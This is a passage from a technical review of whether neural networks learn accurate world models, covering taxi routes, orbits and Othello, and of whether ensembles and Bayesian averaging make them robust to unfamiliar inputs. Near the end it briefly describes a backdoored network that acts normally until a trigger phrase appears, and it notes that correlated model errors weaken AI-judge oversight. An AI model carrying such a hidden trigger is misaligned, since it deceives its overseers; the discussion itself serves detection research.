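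| Training rides | Compression score | Valid rides without detours | With detours on 10% of turns | With detours on 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

These detours were random legal turns. When each detour was instead the turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, even the random-walk network completed only 51% of its rides at the highest detour rate. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by that network's rides. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map.

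Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They could also predict the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal moves they tested at intersections held out from fitting. To check that the network used this information, they changed the taxi's position in the network's internal activity. For 94% of intersections, the network's next move suited the new position in more than half of the trials.

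The rides looked as if they came from a broken map because the network's representations of intersections overlap, with about 4,500 intersections represented in 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can dominate and lead the network to produce a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map.

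Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their diagnosis, though the compression score remained well below 1. A smaller random-walk network with a similarly accurate map made position errors a third as often, which also suggests that a network can have an accurate map without using it reliably.

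The original conclusion is much better supported for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. The random-walk network had far more training data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for plain shortest paths, which may partly explain the difference. But the network trained on shortest paths with varying traffic had 1.7 billion tokens and did no better than the one trained on plain shortest paths. The variety of routes probably matters more, because a learner that sees only efficient routes saves few bits by learning what happens off them.

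The random-walk network's remaining errors seem to come from situations that were rare in training and from how it packs its representations. Neither study averaged several networks, so we can't tell whether averaging would have prevented those errors.

### Ellipses and forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

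They tested the network by training it a little further on a new task and seeing how it extrapolated. A network that organises its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should need few examples to learn quantities that depend on them. They gave the network 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it to predict forces in many other solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all unlike Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass.

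The result is probably less strange than the formulas suggest. A search for a formula will return one even if the network's predictions are just poor, so the network need not have learned five laws of gravity. But the test was fair, since a learner given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated representations for neighbouring bins. After training, the best simple readout of a coordinate from these representations had an R² of only 0.86. This makes it hard to compute distances, which the law of gravity depends on.

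Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. The network then learned a good world model, but one based on Kepler's ellipses rather than on forces. With access to the previous 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and forces with about 0.9. With access to only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for forces.

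The network that used ellipses also predicted better over long periods, because it was less sensitive to noise. The planets in the 2025 simulations did not attract each other, so every orbit was in effect an ellipse, and more data of that kind could never be evidence against a rule that just continues the curve. Whether a network learned Kepler's rule or Newton's therefore depended on the prior, which here means the network's design and the number of positions it received as input.

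Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with radically new situations. Selecting a single rule may also have a disadvantage that nobody in these studies measured. A learner that kept both rules could shift its weight to Newton's as soon as someone asked about forces, whereas a network that kept only the ellipse rule has to learn about forces from scratch.

### The board inside the network

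The best-known evidence for accurate internal models comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no board as input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this is difficult because a single move can flip discs in several directions at once.

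Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the network keeps an internal record of the board. They first thought the record had a complicated form, but Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear readout could recover it. Editing the record changed the moves the network predicted, so the network was using it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process as first updating the record of the board and then working out the legal moves from it. Even a one-layer transformer develops such a record.

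Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board's squares with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. The models had also learned similar features, so the original finding is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

Training data mattered for Othello, as it did for the taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two Othello networks. The one trained on computer-generated games did well on the compression test and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves. The one trained on championship games failed both tests, although the two had scored similarly on older measures. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little information about large parts of the rules. Championship games are also much scarcer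 than computer-generated ones, and the comparison does not separate these two explanations.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello made poor use of the board when they had to learn something new, such as which player had more discs. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on them. When the researchers retrained one network to draw the board, it often put discs on the wrong squares, but the board it drew still had the correct set of legal moves.

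This can be consistent with the evidence for an accurate board, although the two seem to conflict. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network's representations of intersections with the same legal turns were similar but distinguishable. Training a network to predict the next move should make information about legal moves prominent in its representations. Further training may then produce a network that relies on this prominent grouping and misses the finer detail. If so, the network had already learned the board in the first round of training, and the Othello failure comes from the prior or the optimisation in the second. The studies used different networks, though, so this is only a plausible reading.

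### Easy questions, sixteen times

Today's leading models are far larger than the ones in these experiments but still fail on some easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 questions involving tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple instruction. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

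| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest comes from questions it sometimes got right.

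The inconsistent answers come from a single setting of the weights, so they do not show that training selected a wrong rule. The network assigns probability to several answers, and each attempt samples one of them. Taking the most common answer over several attempts would correct many of these errors, but it would not help with questions that the model always gets wrong.

About 8% of wrong answers look like shortcuts: the model gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle although the question had changed an important detail, or it accepted a false premise. Errors of visual perception made up 73%. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Some of the failures on text therefore come from too little computation when answering, rather than from gaps in what the model learned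 in training.

These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Because Kelly and colleagues tested finished models without varying their training, the results can't show whether the models' errors came from a lack of data, an unhelpful prior or poor optimisation.

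They do give some evidence about selection. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11. An error shared by models from three companies is unlikely to come from one training run happening to settle on the wrong hypothesis.

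## Whether averaging several networks helps on unfamiliar inputs

Averaging several networks can correct a mistake only if some of them don't make it. If a network learned a brittle rule because of its random starting weights, networks with different starting weights may have learned a better one. If the rule came from the data or the prior, which all the networks share, they will probably all learn it.

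### Three substitutes for a mixture

Nobody can average over every setting of a large network's weights, so researchers use substitutes. The most common is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks that have the same design but start training from different random weights. Each member is roughly a MAP estimate, so the ensemble gives equal weight to a few separately selected hypotheses, regardless of their posterior probabilities. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storage grows in proportion to the number of members and that every member has to run for each prediction.

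Drawing many settings of the weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions comes closer to a true mixture. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), whose draws would follow the posterior exactly if it ran for long enough. On CIFAR-10, 720 draws took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Separate runs explored different parts of weight space but mostly agreed in their predictions, so the draws probably approximate the mixture well for that architecture and prior. The predictions of deep ensembles were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

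Ensembles of networks trained to disagree are the least like a Bayesian mixture. The networks are trained to give different answers on unlabelled inputs, so an ensemble may include a hypothesis to which the posterior gives almost no weight.

On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than a single network or an ensemble of 50. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar ones. Given a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, it was less confident about the house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. Two methods designed to detect unfamiliar images reached 97% and 99%.

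### Weights that training never tested

Averaging did much worse than a single network when the test images were corrupted. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that on heavily pixelated images, averaging networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was 44% accurate, while a single network trained with weight decay was 69% accurate. On clean images, HMC was about five percentage points more accurate.

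They traced the problem to inputs that never vary. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so the weights attached to them never affect a prediction during training. The data contain no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. HMC draws their values at random from that prior, whereas MAP sets them to zero, where a Gaussian prior has its peak. Noise in the corners then changes the predictions of every sampled network but not those of the MAP network.

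A model with two weights shows how this works. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose x₂ is zero throughout training. The posterior is then proportional to

[ p(w₁) × probability of the training data given w₁ ] × p(w₂),

so w₂ keeps its prior. Suppose there are enough data to fix w₁ at 1, and the second input is in fact irrelevant. For a test input with x₁ = 1, the right answer is always 1, but a sampled network predicts 1 + w₂x₂.

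As with ridge regression, the average prediction in this linear model is the same as MAP's, and only the spread of the predictions grows. Neural networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU cuts off the low predictions but leaves the high ones, which pulls the average upwards:

| Second input at test | MAP prediction | Average, linear model | Standard deviation of linear predictions | Average after a ReLU |
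|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.51 |

MAP does well here only because the second input is irrelevant. If w₂ were a draw from the prior, the wide spread would be appropriate and MAP would be overconfident. The problem is the prior, which treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the image.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relationship. For example, if two pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. Noise tends to break such relationships, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. This fits the results, since noise was among the most harmful corruptions.

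A cruder approximation to the posterior can even be more robust. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared HMC with a variational method that treats every weight as independent, using a small network trained on handwritten digits:

| Test images | MAP | Variational average | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
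| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

So when an approximate method does well on corrupted inputs, we can't assume this is because it is close to the true average.

### Repairing the average

Their main remedy, a prior called EmpCov, gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It raised the average's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3% with a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov made averaging competitive with deep ensembles, although a single MAP network still did better on images with altered contrast. EmpCov barely helped when the brightness of digits changed. Handling those changes required another prior, which kept the sum of each filter's weights near zero.

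Another option is to lower the posterior's temperature by raising the whole posterior to the power 1/T, which multiplies the variance of an untested weight by T. At T = 0.01, the draws lie much closer to the MAP solution. This improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on some other corruptions. Lowering the temperature is the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for misspecification, which gives the data less influence.

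Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, kept the original HMC draws but added a test-time method, ShiftMatch, which adjusts the signals in each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those in training. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points and a deep ensemble's by 12.4. HMC with ShiftMatch clearly outperformed a deep ensemble without it. However, ShiftMatch needs a batch of corrupted test images. It also improves single networks, so much of the gain does not come from averaging.

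Later work supports the original finding. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found that HMC generally did worst on corrupted images. A new sampler with predictions similar to HMC's did worse than deep ensembles at every level of corruption, and its accuracy dropped sharply as corruption increased.

Averaging did help with one kind of shortcut. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the right label to the training digits, then removed them at test time. With a convolutional network, MAP was 48.6% accurate, the HMC average 64.3% and a deep ensemble 73.0%. EmpCov made almost no difference. In a simpler network without convolutions, all the methods scored between 87% and 91%, so the benefit depended heavily on the architecture.

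### Mistakes that networks share

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Suppose each of M predictors has a mean squared error of s², and the product of any two members' errors averages ρs². The average prediction then has a mean squared error of

s² [ ρ + (1−ρ)/M ].

If ρ is 0.6, averaging ten networks reduces the error by 36%, and averaging infinitely many reduces it by only 40%, because the networks share the remaining 60%.

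Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using another measure of similarity, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

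These agreement rates are not values of ρ, and they leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, where combining models can help. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Still, agreement this far above chance makes it unsafe to treat the answers of several language models as independent evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

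### Ensembles of language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error an ensemble can reveal. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. They split the rest into two parts:

average member's avoidable loss = reduction in loss from averaging + ensemble's remaining avoidable loss.

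They averaged the members' log probabilities and rescaled the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With this kind of average, the first term on the right depends only on how much the members disagree. The second term includes any mistakes that all the members share, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

Disagreement and the remaining error both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. In a family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement should therefore account for a growing share of the avoidable loss, although the estimated share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss. Among the larger public models, disagreement was also a better guide to where a single model's predictions could improve than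 that model's own uncertainty. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues judged this against a stronger reference model, so the test would miss any error that the reference model shared.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that disagreement falls because a large network already behaves like an average of smaller networks inside it. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large image models into diverse parts. If so, a single set of weights could average over these smaller networks as well as over sources within its context.

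On ordinary text, a larger model usually still beats an ensemble that uses the same amount of compute, though Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the gap generally narrows as the models get larger. On specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checkable proofs, the ensemble members could disagree several times as much as on ordinary text, and some ensembles did better than a larger model. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also reports that ensembles of small language models outperform larger models on data unlike their training data.

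The comparison changes if data are scarce and computing power is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. They estimated that a single model's loss would level off at 3.43 however large it became, while an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34. Three members were enough to get below 3.43. They then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. A point-estimate learner can therefore get much of the benefit of averaging while running only one network, at least on familiar text. The paper's loss comparisons used new text from the same source as the training data, so they are not evidence about brittleness.

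Researchers often save money by letting the members share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement. If the members share a fraction b of their training, the fraction of disagreement lost is about 0.857 × b^0.445. They also tested LoRA, which freezes a trained network and adds a small set of new weights for each member. The formula and their LoRA measurements give these estimates:

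| How members share training | Disagreement left |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% |
| First 50% | 37% |
| First 62.5% | 30% |
| First 62.5%, then separate LoRA weights | 8% to 15% |
| First 90% | 18% |

Penalizing the networks for agreeing made them disagree more, but mostly by making the individual networks worse, so the ensemble hardly improved.

Methods that need little computation can still be useful for a narrow task. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) approximates the posterior over a fine-tuned model's added weights and uses four draws from it to make predictions. On six tests of common-sense reasoning with the seven-billion-parameter model Llama 2, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. Its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was the second lowest, and the method with the lowest error was clearly less accurate. For text classification, *Torch-Uncertainty*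 (2025) trained three classifiers on top of a shared language model, BERT. They gave the best overall results for accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar text. But an error in the shared model can affect all three classifiers, and good calibration on familiar questions does not show that a model will detect when a shortcut has failed.

### Training networks to disagree

Random starting weights do little to diversify an ensemble when one rule is much easier to learn than another. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used training photographs in which every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land. A network could therefore get every label right from either the bird or the background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

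DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads are trained to predict the training labels, while their answers on unlabelled images from the new setting are pushed towards statistical independence. The method uses independence because a head rewarded simply for disagreeing could use the same background as the other head and give the opposite answer. Lee and colleagues then labelled the 16 images on which the heads disagreed most and kept the head that did better. That head was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination. The same selection step gave only 36.0% with the ordinary ensemble, which had probably not learned a good alternative to select.

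DivDis succeeds by keeping two hypotheses until new labels can separate them and then selecting one, not by averaging. If one head uses the bird and the other the background, their average is undecided whenever the two conflict. A true mixture might have given the bird rule too little weight to be useful. If that rule takes 900 bits more to describe than a background rule that fits perfectly, it has only 2^(−900) of the background rule's weight.

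On the earlier task that paired handwritten digits with cars and trucks, DivDis scored over 75% when the pairs no longer matched, while three other methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to identify the better head. On detecting tumours in images from a new hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method that also used unlabelled images.

The method depends on having suitable unlabelled images. If those images also showed water birds only against water, training on them would not push the heads to separate the bird from the background. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, take a similar approach, training models to agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that both methods were highly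 sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data, that diversity alone was not enough, and that adding more hypotheses did not fix either problem. Training only on difficult examples isn't a reliable substitute either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that it leads either to the same solutions as a random ensemble or to reliance on spurious cues.

Hostile hypotheses would be even harder to expose. A network that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input would answer differently from a harmless network only if the unlabelled data contained that phrase or something the network treats the same way.

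### Separating averaging from the prior

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. HMC and MAP use different parts of the same posterior, deep ensembles contain several MAP solutions, and DivDis adds both unlabelled data and new labels. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on the same data under two priors, such as the ordinary Gaussian and EmpCov. For each prior, it would compare single posterior draws, the average of many draws, and the MAP network on the same unfamiliar inputs.

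The difference between single draws and their average would measure the benefit of averaging, because the prior and data are the same for both. The difference between the two averages would measure the benefit of the better prior. In the two-weight model with a ReLU and x₂ = 10, the expected squared errors are:

| Prior variance of the untested weight | Single draw | Average | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
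| 1 | 50.5 | 12.3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.007 | 0 |

Averaging removes about three quarters of the error under the wide prior, but switching to the narrower prior removes more than 98% of it, even with a single draw. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared MAP and averaging under the Gaussian prior, but reported only the average for EmpCov. Comparing the two under EmpCov as well would help show how much of its benefit requires averaging.

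The experiment should also include failures that the new prior was not designed to prevent, since EmpCov helped with noise but not with the planted pixels. The nested arithmetic problems that Yang, Li and colleagues used would suit a test on transformers. The test could compare single models with averages of ten, for both full-sequence and recursive models, on problems where the planted shortcut fails. The recursive models' restricted view acts like a better prior. If ten averaged full-sequence models still follow the shortcut while a single recursive model avoids it, the prior matters more than averaging for that kind of brittleness.
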